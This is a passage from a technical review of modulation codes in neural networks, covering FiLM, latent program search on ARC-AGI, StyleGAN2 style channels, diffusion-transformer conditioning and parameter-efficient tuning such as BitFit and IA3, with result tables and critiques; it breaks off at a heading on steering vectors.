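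| What is new in the test puzzles | Neural Interpreter, familiar puzzles | Neural Interpreter, test | Vision transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Attribute values between familiar ones | 87.9% | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Pairs of familiar triples | 68.6% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairs of attributes | 69.5% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| The triples themselves | 79.9% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
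| Attribute values outside the familiar range | 91.8% | 19.4% | 16.4% |

The Neural Interpreter beats the transformer in every row, and in four of the six rows it had the best test result of all the networks compared. But the third row isolates composition best, because training covered every triple and only the pairing is new. There it loses 23 points and is only one point ahead of a transformer without functions or codes. In the last two rows it is not far above guessing. On new triples, an older design with better image features reached 24.6%.

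Gondal and colleagues also ran the trained network with half its function iterations, and it kept at least 70% of its accuracy on every test set. They present this as a way to save computation. On the two hardest sets, though, 70% of the original accuracy is only about 14%, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

### A thousand modules

*Neural Attentive Circuits* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2022), by several of the same researchers, enlarges the design to more than a thousand modules, each with its own signature and code. The signatures now determine which modules exchange information, and modules with closer signatures are more likely to be connected. The codes still scale the inputs of shared linear layers, but the multipliers start close to 1, so at first the codes leave the inputs nearly unchanged.

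Rahaman and colleagues started from Perceiver IO, a general-purpose transformer, and added the parts of their design one at a time. They trained each version on small photographs and also tested it on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects.

| Network | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver IO | 58.9% | 17.6% |
| + a code for each module | 58.9% | 18.0% |
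| + fixed sparse connections | 58.3% | 18.5% |
| + learned connections (four variants) | 60.3–60.8% | 19.4–20.0% |

Codes alone changed almost nothing, and most of the improvement came from learning the connections. The modules were also highly redundant. Rahaman and colleagues removed more than 80% of them from a trained network, which made it about eight times faster and reduced performance by less than 3%.

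In another version, one input determines the program that processes the other. The task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. A generator takes the sentence and outputs all the signatures and codes, and the resulting circuit processes the photographs. The circuits clustered by type of reasoning, with sentences about exact numbers in one area and sentences about spatial relations in another. However, Rahaman and colleagues plotted the circuits' connections, not their codes. Similar wording could also produce these clusters, since sentences of one type share words. The network answered about 64% of these yes-or-no questions correctly.

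### Searching for a program at test time

All the codes so far came from training or from a generator. Programmers face a different problem when they must find a program from a few examples of what it should do. The ARC-AGI benchmark consists of such problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The Latent Program Network, which Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, built for this purpose, treats the rule as a point in code space. An encoder turns each example pair into a vector, and the average of these vectors is a first guess at the code z. A decoder receives z and an input grid and predicts the output grid. If the guess doesn't reproduce the examples, the network improves it by gradient ascent with all weights frozen:

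z ← z + α ∇_z Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, z)

Each step, of size α, moves the code in the direction that makes the known outputs y_i more probable given their inputs x_i. Dupont and colleagues' functa system finds the code for an image in a similar way. The decoder here receives the code as one extra vector at the start of the input sequence, so it is not a modulated network. The results therefore apply to codes in general rather than to scales and shifts specifically.

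In a simple test of the search, each input is a black grid with one blue pixel, and the rule is to paste a certain 4-by-4 pattern at that pixel. About half the cells of each pattern were colored in training, but all of them were colored in the test. The network got none of these right without search and 88% right after 100 steps of search. The usual alternative, adjusting the weights of a comparable network on the same examples, never got above 2%. So the code space contained working codes far from those used in training, and the gradient led to them. However, the "program" here is little more than a list of 16 colors. If a network can paste any pattern, the code only has to supply the pattern, not a new procedure.

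On ARC-AGI itself, Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a network with 178 million parameters on generated variants of the 400 public training puzzles. On the separate evaluation puzzles, search doubled its accuracy from 7.75% to 15.5%. Nearly all of the gain came early, and a further hundredfold increase in computation added only a quarter of a point. Adjusting the weights instead eventually reached 15% to 16%. For comparison, they cite the large language model o3-preview, which scored 75.7% at $200 per puzzle. They suspect that the training puzzles were too few and too similar to produce a rich code space.

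This kind of search depends heavily on how the network is trained. On an easier version of the pattern task, a network trained without search reached 67.5% after 100 steps of search at test time, while one trained with a single step of search reached 99.5%.

### A frozen interpreter that could not run new codes

Tiny Recursive Models are a useful comparison because their codes were not trained for search. These networks have only 7 million parameters and apply the same layers repeatedly, and they were among the best open systems on ARC-AGI in 2025. Each puzzle has an identification number and a learned embedding, which serves as its code. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the network never receives a puzzle's example pairs together with the test grid. It trains on the examples as separate items, so they can affect the answer only through the embedding.

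Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the correct identification number with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the embedding might retrieve a "program" for the puzzle and that the rest of the network might be a shared interpreter, but they note that they did not look inside the network to check. The drop to zero is weak evidence for this idea, because without the right embedding the network has no information about which rule to apply. Any system that stores the rule in its code would fail the same way.

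The repeated layers also do less step-by-step work than the comparison with an interpreter implies. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the answers were right for 38% of the puzzles after the first pass and 40.5% after the last.

A better test is to freeze the network and train only embeddings for new puzzles. If the network is a general interpreter, this should be enough to solve them. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) tried this on puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, using a network trained on the easier ARC-AGI-1, and the score was near zero. Training all the weights worked better. A network pretrained on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and then adapted this way scored 6.67% in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Because the new puzzles were harder, the failure of the frozen network doesn't prove that new embeddings would never work, but it does count against calling these layers an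 interpreter.

McGovern directly makes the comparison with the Latent Program Network. One likely reason the outcomes differ is that Macfarlane and Bonnet's decoder is trained to take codes that an encoder computes from examples and use them to predict a pair the encoder did not receive. In a Tiny Recursive Model, the embeddings and weights adjust to each other, and nothing in training makes the space between the embeddings usable.

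### From one vector to a sequence of tokens

Macfarlane and Bonnet's network was poor at composition, and with two other researchers they tried a different kind of code. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) introduces their Neural Language Interpreter, in which a program is a sequence of tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512. An execution network applies one token to the current state, then the next token to the result, so a longer program takes more steps. One special token means "do nothing", which allows for short programs.

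Discrete tokens have no gradient, so training and search use mixtures of tokens that gradually sharpen until one token dominates. The result of each step also passes through a distribution over the same symbols as the final output, so in a program that transforms lists of numbers, each intermediate result is close to a valid list. This probably helps a token have the same effect wherever it occurs in a program.

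Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on sequences of 20 symbols, using tasks that differed from training in length or combination.

| Training tasks | New tasks | Latent Program Network with search | Token programs, no search | Token programs with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the sequence by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 | 3% | 0% | 99% |
| Shift by 7 to 9 | Shift by 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
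| One operation, such as reversing | Two or more operations in a row | 29% | 17% | 91% |

These gains are much larger than any the Neural Interpreter showed over an ordinary transformer. As the column without search shows, the encoder almost never proposed the right program for a new task, but the execution network could run that program once the search had found it. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the step-by-step execution or the discrete tokens, average accuracy on new tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

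The programs are also partly readable. In the first task, token 231 shifts the sequence by one place and token 476 by two. The network encodes a shift of three as 231 231 231 and a shift of four as 231 476 231. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search found four copies of 231 and two of 476, which add up correctly (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8). The token numbers are arbitrary, so someone has to run the tokens to learn what they do. After that, a reader can work out what a new sequence does from its tokens, which is not possible with the components of a code vector.

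On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that sort, filter and add up lists of integers, the advantage was smaller. Token programs did better than the Latent Program Network's single vector on longer programs and new combinations of operations, but worse when familiar kinds of operations came in a new order or a known operation got new variants. Both methods learned only from inputs and outputs, yet they were competitive with a system trained on the true programs.

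The search takes a lot of computation, with 100 gradient steps from each of 1,024 starting points, or 8,192 starting points for the combined operations. The language is also limited, because a token can't take an argument, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate tokens, and a program can't branch on its input. Like the Latent Program Network, this system feeds its codes to the network as vectors and doesn't use them to scale features, so it doesn't show whether modulated layers could execute such token programs equally well.

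## What can be read from the codes of a trained network?

Training produces the numbers in a code vector, and nobody assigns them meanings. To find out what they mean, researchers compare codes, remove parts of them, or change them and watch what the network does. This has worked surprisingly well for two well-studied networks. In the FiLM network for CLEVR, similar questions get similar codes, and adding and subtracting codes can correct wrong answers. In StyleGAN2, some individual scales each control one visible attribute, such as gray hair, but many attributes have no scale of their own. The more convincing results come from changing a code and running the network, not from looking at the numbers.

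### The scales and shifts that FiLM learned

Perez and colleagues ran their trained network on the CLEVR validation questions and recorded every scale and shift. The scales range from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, and 36% of them are negative. The shifts range from −9 to 16, and 76% of them are negative. They conclude that, depending on the question, the scales shut off or suppress many feature maps and strongly amplify a few, and the shifts select which activations pass the ReLU.

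The conclusion about shifts fits the ReLU threshold of −β/γ. Batch normalization comes just before FiLM in this network and gives each feature a mean of about 0, so with a positive scale and a negative shift, only above-average values pass through the ReLU.

The 36% is harder to interpret, because a negative scale means little unless its sign changes from one question to another. If we reverse the sign of all the weights that produce one feature map, and also reverse the sign of that map's scale for every question, the two changes cancel and the network gives the same answers. A histogram that pools all questions and feature maps can't show whether a scale's sign changes between questions. The size of a scale is similarly arbitrary, because the fixed weights around a feature map can cancel a tenfold increase in its scale and shift.

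A scale of zero is different because no rewriting of this kind can make it nonzero. The peak at zero is therefore the most informative part of the histogram. However, a feature map with a scale of zero and a positive shift still outputs a constant, and separate histograms for scales and shifts don't show how often a zero scale occurs with a positive shift.

Statistics for individual feature maps are more informative. The generator often sets some maps to zero and rarely does so for others. Some maps get nearly the same scale for every question, while for others the scale varies widely. Perez and colleagues also examined one arbitrarily chosen map in the first block, which seems to detect gray and brown. FiLM changed this map's activations on objects of certain colors when the question was about particular colors, but not when the question didn't involve color.

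### Questions with similar codes

*Feature-wise transformations* plots the codes of the same network one feature map at a time. Each dot shows the scale and shift that one question produces for that map. Across 16 randomly chosen maps and 256 questions, each map's dots form their own cluster. In some clusters mostly the scale varies, in others mostly the shift, and in others the two change together.

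Some maps have several sub-clusters. In map 76 of the first FiLM layer, questions about color gather in one of them. Map 26 has three, each with many types of question. They make more sense when the dots are colored by the words in the question. One contains questions about objects in front of others, and another questions about objects behind others. Map 92 separates questions that mention "matte" and "rubber" from those that mention "shiny" and "metallic".

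The maps in these examples were chosen for their visible sub-clusters, and where the question type didn't explain the sub-clusters, the words in the questions were tried instead. Each layer has 128 maps and CLEVR questions contain dozens of words, so a few matches could arise by chance. A stricter test would be to choose the map and the word first and then check them on new questions.

Codes for the style-transfer network of Ghiasi and colleagues don't show these sub-clusters. The article concludes that the way networks use FiLM seems to vary between problems, inputs and even features. It identifies no single mechanism and suggests that one explanation is unlikely to cover every problem.

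Perez and colleagues used t-SNE to view all the scales and shifts of a layer at once. This method arranges points from a high-dimensional space on a plane so that close neighbors tend to stay close. They plotted 3,000 questions, using a version of the network with six modulated blocks. In the first layer, questions about the same property lie together. For example, questions that ask for an object's color are near questions that ask whether two objects have the same color. In the last layer, these two types are far apart and the questions group by operation, with comparisons of shape, size and material all in one area. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that the network works from low-level to high-level functions, although they did not build that order into it.

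t-SNE preserves neighborhoods but not distances, so the sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot and the gaps between them may mean nothing. Clusters by question type are also to be expected when a generator takes words as input, because questions of one type share much of their wording.

But the wording of the questions can't explain why the grouping changes between layers. Every layer's scales and shifts are a linear function of the same 4,096-number summary of the question, so training must have made different layers pick out different parts of it. The change between layers is therefore better evidence than the clusters themselves, though it doesn't prove that the image network carries out those functions in that order. Networks with fewer FiLM layers are about as accurate but show the pattern less clearly, so the task doesn't require it.

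For paintings, t-SNE groups the codes only loosely by artist. One isolated cluster consists of sketches by Rembrandt and Ivan Shishkin, whose paintings look quite different. In this case the codes reflect a visual similarity that the artists' names don't capture.

### What happens without the scales or the shifts

Plots of codes show what varies with the question, but not whether the network uses that variation. To test this, Perez and colleagues took the trained network and replaced its scales with their average over the training set, so that the scales no longer depended on the question. They then did the same with the shifts. The table compares the losses with those of the networks they had trained from the start with fixed scales or without shifts.

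| What no longer depends on the question | Accuracy lost if changed after training | Accuracy lost if trained that way |
|---|---|---|
| Scales | 65.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifts | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

The task hardly needs variable scales, since a network trained without them still reached 95.9%. The scales seem to account for nearly all of the performance in the first column because averaging them after training measures how much this particular network came to rely on them.

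The 65.4-point drop also overstates how much information the network lost. With its scales averaged, the network was right about 32% of the time, although its shifts still depended on the question. A baseline that uses only the category of each question gets 41.8%, so averaging the scales must have disrupted the network's processing as well as removing information.

One likely reason is that replacing a scale with its average can itself disrupt the network. Suppose a feature map has a scale of 0 for nine questions out of ten and a scale of 10 for the tenth. Its average is 1. Using that average turns the map on for the nine questions where it should be off and cuts it to a tenth of its usual strength for the other. In this network, that can happen in up to 512 feature maps at once. Perez and colleagues also added random noise to the scales and shifts, and noise in the scales did more harm,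 but adding noise disrupts the network in much the same way as averaging.

The small loss from averaging the shifts is ambiguous too. The shifts may contain little information about the question, or they may mostly repeat information in the scales, in which case removing either one alone can look harmless.

### Adding and subtracting questions

Changing a code in a planned way gives stronger evidence than removing it. Word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use for words, are known for sums such as "king" − "man" + "woman", which lands near "queen". Perez and colleagues tried the same with the scales and shifts of whole questions:

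code("How many cyan cubes are there?") ≈ code("How many cyan spheres are there?") + code("How many brown cubes are there?") − code("How many brown spheres are there?")

This works if a code is roughly a sum of separate contributions, one for the color, one for the shape and one for everything else. The contributions for "brown" and "sphere" then cancel on the right-hand side, leaving those for "cyan", "cube" and everything else.

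They tested it on the version of CLEVR with swapped colors, where cyan cubes are new to the network. A parser chose the three familiar questions automatically. It found a suitable combination for about a third of the test questions, and on those, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. Over all questions with swapped colors, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.8%.

If every code were an exact sum, the arithmetic would give the same result as the generator. For familiar combinations it nearly does, and the accuracy is the same. After further training on the swapped colors, the difference disappears for cyan cubes as well. So the codes are close to additive for combinations the generator was trained on, and the method helps because it applies the same rule to combinations that were missing from training.

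The corrected answers also help locate the fault. In one example, the network wrongly answers that a big blue cylinder is made of rubber. With the combined code it gives the correct answer, metal. The picture and the image network's weights are the same in both cases, so the image network could compute the right answer, and the error came from the scales and shifts that the generator supplied. *Feature-wise transformations* draws this conclusion and adds that the image network can also be at fault, since a style-transfer network trained without any striped paintings may be unable to draw stripes, whatever its code.

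A single correction is weak evidence when there are only two possible materials, since any change that flips the answer will correct it. A gain of 9.2 points across many questions is much harder to explain that way, though a control with random changes of the same size would have settled the question. The gain amounts to about a third of the original errors. Where the remaining errors arise is unknown, because a sum that fails to correct an answer may be the wrong code, or the image network may have a real limit. Ghiasi and colleagues found that their network performs worse on new paintings if it has trained on few styles, and here too the generator, the modulated network or both could be responsible.

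Moving gradually from one question's code to another's can also change the network's behavior gradually, although nobody trained it to do this. The predicted number often moves steadily from one answer to the other as the code moves from "How many cyan things are there?" to "How many brown things are there?" The locations that the network uses shift gradually across the picture as the code moves from a question about the red thing left of the sphere to one about the red thing right of it.

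Some smoothness is inevitable, because a small change to the scales can make only a small change to the network's internal values. Passing through the numbers in order is less trivial, and fits with 96.1% of the network's counting mistakes being off by one. But a code halfway between "cyan" and "brown" doesn't correspond to any question, so it has no right answer. The sub-clusters are another reason for caution, because a point halfway between two of them may be far from every code the network has used. Mixtures of painting styles are easier to judge, and the method works well on them, perhaps because their codes have no such gaps.

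### Single channels that control one attribute

Image generators are convenient for this research because anyone can see what a change does. In StyleGAN2, a separate affine map for each modulated layer turns w, a vector of 512 numbers, into that layer's scales. A generator for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 scales, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the layers that turn feature maps into colors. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the set of these scales StyleSpace and asked whether individual scales, or style channels, have meanings.

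They first compared codes at different stages of the generator with three existing measures, each of which is at most 1:

- Disentanglement is high if each number in the code relates to at most one attribute.
- Completeness is high if each attribute relates to at most one number.
- Informativeness is high if the code predicts the attributes accurately.

They generated 500,000 faces and used 40 trained classifiers to rate attributes such as smiling and gray hair. For the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, they kept only the faces with the most extreme ratings.

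| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial random vector | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Scales (StyleSpace) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The attributes can be predicted almost as well from w as from the scales, so the scales' advantage lies in how they arrange the information. The advantage doesn't come from there being more scales than numbers in w. When Wu and colleagues gave every layer its own w, for a total of 9,216 numbers, disentanglement was 0.54, compared with 0.63 for the scales on the same images.

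These scores measure how well a channel predicts an attribute, but a channel can predict an attribute without controlling it, so Wu and colleagues next looked for channels with a local effect. For each of 1,000 generated images, they computed how strongly a small change in each channel would alter each part of the picture, and compared the result with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region was the most affected in a majority of images and the next most common region was the most affected at most half as often.

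In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) passed the test for a local effect, and most of these controlled clothes or hair. The shares were 15% in a generator of cars and 8% in a generator of bedrooms. None of the 3,040 channels in the color layers had a local effect, and changing them altered colors but not shapes. Local channels can be very specific. One changes whether an ear is visible, another changes the ear's shape, and another adds an earring.

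A second method starts from an attribute. Collect some portraits with gray hair, and express each channel's value as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated faces. Then rank the channels by

θ = |mean of these values| / (standard deviation of these values)

For example, if a channel is on average 3 units above normal in gray-haired portraits and varies by 0.5, it scores 6. A channel that is 1 unit above normal and varies by 1 scores 1. The highest-scoring channels are consistently far from normal in gray-haired portraits.

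Wu and colleagues applied this to 26 attributes with 1,000 portraits each, then changed the 30 highest-ranked channels one at a time and inspected the results. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. For example, channel 286 of layer 11 controls gray hair. Far fewer examples are often enough. With 20 portraits and a search limited to channels active in the right region, a verified channel was among the top five more than 92% of the time for the three attributes they tried.

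The weak point is how the channels were selected. The researchers inspected 30 channels per attribute and judged by eye which ones worked, so the 16 successes partly reflect the number of channels searched. They also describe their judgment of which local channels are meaningful as subjective. Among the ten most localized channels in each region, they accepted all ten for eyebrows but only four for ears. However, the top-ranked channel was a correct one for 14 of the 16 attributes, which a search through mostly useless channels would not produce.

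Wu and colleagues also used classifiers to measure how much an edit changed other attributes. For gender, gray hair and lipstick, editing one channel changed other attributes less than did two earlier methods, which move w or many scales together. The classifiers can be wrong. For example, the lipstick classifier can miss strong lipstick on a man, because it was trained on photographs in which mostly women wear lipstick. Wu and colleagues therefore compared changes in the classifiers' scores rather than their yes-or-no outputs.

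Editing a single channel also takes the generator outside its normal range. The 512 numbers in w determine all 9,088 scales, so the generator can reach only a small part of StyleSpace by itself, and changing one scale alone generally leaves that part. Small steps outside it still give realistic faces, but larger ones can fail. When Wu and colleagues fitted codes to real photographs, adjusting all 9,088 scales freely reproduced a photograph most accurately, but later edits to such codes caused obvious artifacts. Fitting only w gave a poorer likeness but more natural edits. The channels' meanings therefore hold only near the codes that the generator normally produces.

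### Attributes that resist

For ten of the 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues found no single channel that controlled the attribute cleanly: bags under the eyes, big nose, high cheekbones, youth, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair, straight hair, big lips and chubbiness. They had already dropped 14 other attributes as too rare or too common, too subjective, or too close to neutral, so the 26 were a favorable selection.

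In some cases the search missed channels that exist, since the method based on regions did find channels for arched and bushy eyebrows. More often the attribute occurs together with others in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling and big lips with skin color. Youth involves several features, and wrinkles, glasses and gray hair have their own channels, so making a face older requires changing several channels at once.

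Even the successful matches between channels and attributes aren't one-to-one. The channel for earrings also affects apparent gender. One channel controls both black and blond hair. Wu and colleagues list eight channels for bangs and four for a receding hairline, and three are on both lists. A user's list of attributes doesn't have to match the distinctions the generator makes.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, criticized StyleSpace for its lack of control over global features such as age. They trained a small classifier, with only 30 examples per class, to predict an attribute from the code, then moved the code in steps along the classifier's gradient instead of looking for fixed channels. The gradient's direction depends on the current code, so two faces may need different changes to look older. To limit side effects, they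 set to zero the entries of the direction that matter most for correlated attributes such as glasses.

In side-by-side pictures, the method produced ages that were easier to tell apart than StyleSpace's. But it provides a way to edit images, not a meaning for each number in the code. If the right change depends on the starting point, a list of what each channel means can't be complete.

Edits are also hard to confine to one part of an image, because one code influences the whole image. Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) point out in *StyleFusion* that an edit to the hair can also change the face. They trained a network to combine two codes by mixing their values in each style channel, so that one code determines, for example, the hair and the other determines the rest. Another network first has to match the two codes in pose and other global features. Hair and face therefore aren't independent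 sets of channels that someone could simply swap.

### Directions from the weights alone

All of these methods need generated images, classifiers or examples. In 2020, Shen and Zhou proposed using only the weights that turn w into scales. According to Wu and colleagues, the method computes eigenvectors from these weights and uses those with the largest eigenvalues as editing directions.

The reasoning goes as follows. Let the scales be s = Aw + b. If we move w by a vector n of length 1, the scales change by An, whatever w was before. The squared length of this change is

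|An|² = nᵀ(AᵀA)n

and it is largest when n is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue. The next eigenvector gives the largest change among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

For example, let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 1 changes the scales by 3 along the first direction but only by 1 along the second, so the method would try (1, 1) first.

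This factorization needs no images or labels and takes almost no computation. But, as Wu and colleagues object, a person still has to label the directions afterward, by looking at many of them and deciding what each one does. The calculation also measures the change in the scales rather than in the picture, so a large change to scales that later layers don't use would rank high but have no visible effect. Finally, the eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, but the directions for age and glasses need not be.

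Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to diffusion models in *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing*. They use eigenvectors of the self-attention weights as editing directions, without extra data or training, and report 60% less editing time than existing methods. Their result supports the general claim that one can find useful directions from the weights alone, but it isn't evidence about modulation codes, because the weights they factorize belong to attention layers.

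### The codes of diffusion transformers

The codes of diffusion transformers look unpromising at first, because those for different classes point in nearly the same direction. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six models that generate images for a thousand classes, and measured the cosine similarity between the codes of different classes. Each code has 1,152 numbers and is the sum of a class vector and a time-step vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.90 for the original diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie and between 0.978 and 0.995 for the five later models. It was above 0.999 in models that generate people in given poses or sound for given videos.

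The codes for a goldfish and a truck can be this similar because they share a large component, even if the rest of each code is specific to its class. Suppose every code is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a class-specific vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Any two codes then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although their class-specific parts have a similarity of 0. The time-step vector is an obvious candidate for the common part, because it is the same for all classes at a given step. In support of this, Pham and colleagues found similar redundancy in convolutional diffusion models when they included the time-step vector in the code, but not when they left it out.

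They also found that a few entries are much larger than the rest and that most of the variation between codes lies in 15 to 20 entries. To test which entries matter, they set some to zero at every denoising step in one of the models, REPA. In the table, a lower FID and a higher inception score are better. The inception score rises when a classifier recognizes the images confidently and finds many different classes among them.

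| Entries set to zero | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176 |
| The 448 smallest | 7.21 | 172 |
| The 762 smallest | 9.22 | 125 |
| The 1,110 smallest | 56.2 | 20 |
| The 2 largest | 7.85 | 164 |
| The 8 largest | 524 | 2 |

Removing the 448 smallest entries, 39% of the code, makes almost no difference. Pham and colleagues say that quality stays largely intact even without two thirds of the entries, but removing that many lowers the inception score by 29%, so the smaller entries are still useful.

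Removing the eight largest entries completely ruins the images, and Pham and colleagues conclude that these entries hold most of the meaning. This alone doesn't prove it, since an entry could be vital to the network and still be the same for every class. Setting each entry to its average over all classes would be a better test, because it would remove only the differences between classes. A t-SNE plot gives the claim some support, because the classes stay separate if the plot uses only the large entries and merge if it uses only the small ones.

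### Editing through modulation vectors

Text-to-image models usually receive the prompt in two forms, word by word through attention and as a single summary vector through modulation. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, set this vector to zero in two fast models. In HiDream-Fast, image quality didn't fall. In FLUX schnell, it fell for short prompts but hardly changed for prompts of 77 tokens. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' result for adaLN.

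But the modulation path can still have a strong effect if someone pushes it. Starodubcev and colleagues change the code y for a prompt p and time step t to

ŷ = y(p, t) + w · (y(p₊, t) − y(p₋, t))

where p₊ and p₋ are two short texts and the number w sets the strength. With "long hair" and "short hair", the person in the picture gets longer hair. With "modern car" and "old car", the whole style of the car changes. This is the same kind of arithmetic that Perez and colleagues used on questions, and it needs no training.

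The method also improved object counts and hands, which image models often get wrong. In FLUX schnell, the share of pictures with the right number of objects rose from 56% to 65% on a standard test. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the hands in the edited version 59% of the time. Starodubcev and colleagues chose the texts for each purpose, so these results involve some selection. For counting, p₊ contains the number of objects that the prompt already asks for, so the edit reinforces part of the prompt. If w is too large, the model starts to ignore the rest of the prompt.

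Editing the modulation vector to improve hands made the attention layers focus more on the word "hands" and related words. So part of the vector's effect comes from changing how other layers use the prompt, and someone who looked only at the scales and shifts would miss it.

Their most surprising experiment used COSMOS, a model whose modulation had received only the time step. They trained a small network to turn a text summary into an addition to the code and left everything else frozen. The addition alone did not improve the images, but when they also applied the arithmetic, people preferred the results for their appearance in 60% of comparisons. The frozen layers could evidently respond usefully to codes unlike any they had received in training.

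FiLM's scales gave the opposite result. Averaging them greatly reduced the network's accuracy, even though the task can be learned without them. Here, the network responds strongly to changes in the text summary, but removing it has almost no effect. Removing a signal shows how the network uses it under normal conditions, while a new code can bring out abilities that the network doesn't normally use.

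A single modulation vector affects the whole picture, so recent work adds separate changes for separate parts. *XVerse* (2025) modifies the modulation of the text tokens, which gives control over the identity and attributes of individual subjects. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) starts from reference photographs of several people. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and a small trained network turns that vector into an offset, which is added to the code only for the tokens that represent that face. Yuan reports better likenesses, especially with many people in one picture. But the system also restricts which tokens can exchange information and retrains parts of the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the offsets alone.

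The effect of changing a code also depends on when in the denoising process it is changed. *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* uses a small network to correct the modulation of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the corrections help most in the early steps. The unmodified model scored 29.15 on an automatic measure of human preference. Corrections in the first half of the steps raised the score to 29.97, corrections in the middle steps raised it to 29.38, and corrections in the last half lowered it to 27.75. The picture's layout forms early, so early changes to the code can affect what the picture shows, while later changes mostly affect fine detail.

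## Where do language models use the same mechanism?

Language models rarely contain FiLM layers, but several standard ways of adapting a trained model are feature-wise modulation under other names. Training only the biases, training scale vectors and adding steering vectors all shift or scale separate features without changing the weight matrices. Low-rank adapters change the matrices and can mix features, so they only resemble modulation. The exception is a design in which a code sets the strengths of fixed adapter parts. Prompts resemble modulation even less, because they act through attention.

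The table compares the methods for a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The code is c, and A and B are narrow matrices.

| Method | What the layer computes | Numbers in the code | Folds into the weights? | Who chooses the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only tuning | Wx + c | 4,096 | Yes | The operator, by loading a task's biases |
| Scale vector | c ⊗ Wx | 4,096 | Yes | The operator, for each task |
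| Steering vector | Wx + αc | 4,096 and a strength α | Yes, if every token gets the same one | The operator, who can also adjust α |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 8 | (W + BA)x | 65,536 (A and B) | Yes | The operator, for each task or user |
| Adapter generated from text, rank 8 | (W + BA)x | 65,536 (A and B) | Yes | Whoever writes the text |
| Fixed adapter with generated scales, rank 8 | (W + B diag(c) A)x | 8 | Yes | Whoever writes the text |

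Many language models also modulate their own features. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, each feed-forward layer computes two vectors from the same token and multiplies them entry by entry. This is self-conditioning, as in Squeeze-and-Excitation networks, so nobody can choose the code separately from the text. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists many recent designs that use entrywise products.

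### Trained biases and trained scales

*BitFit* (2021) introduced the simplest method, which freezes every weight matrix of a pretrained model and trains only the biases, so each task gets its own list of shifts. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, of which this method trains about 100,000. The review *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an average score of 85.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 86.4 for training every parameter. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) notes that training a random selection of parameters does not work as well, and Frankle and colleagues found much the same in image classifiers.

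Scale vectors entered language models with IA3, a method from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). In attention, the model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the tokens whose keys match best contribute most of their values to the result. IA3 trains one scale for each feature of the keys and values, and one for each hidden unit of the feed-forward layer:

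k = l_k ⊗ (W_k x)

v = l_v ⊗ (W_v x)

y = W_2 (l_ff ⊗ g(W_1 x))

where g is the nonlinear function. A key scale changes how much one feature counts when the model matches queries with keys. The first two vectors fold into the rows of W_k and W_v. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) treats the third as a remaining cost at run time, but it folds too, into the columns of W_2. Leaving the scales unfolded has an advantage, since examples from different tasks can then share a batch, each with its own scales.

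IA3's scales amount to about 0.02% of the 3 billion parameters in T0-3B. With only a few training examples per task, they beat low-rank adapters 16 times their size, but the adapters do better on larger datasets. *RoSA* (2024) reports that IA3 did poorly on math problems and database queries, probably because it has too few parameters to fit them.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) measured the trade-off in models that predict brain activity from a network's internal features. IA3's 57,344 scales achieved 62% of the improvement from a low-rank adapter, with 0.64% as many trained numbers. They saved no training time, because most of it goes into running the frozen network. Each step took 13.1 seconds, compared with 11.4 for a different kind of adapter 149 times as large.

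### Steering vectors

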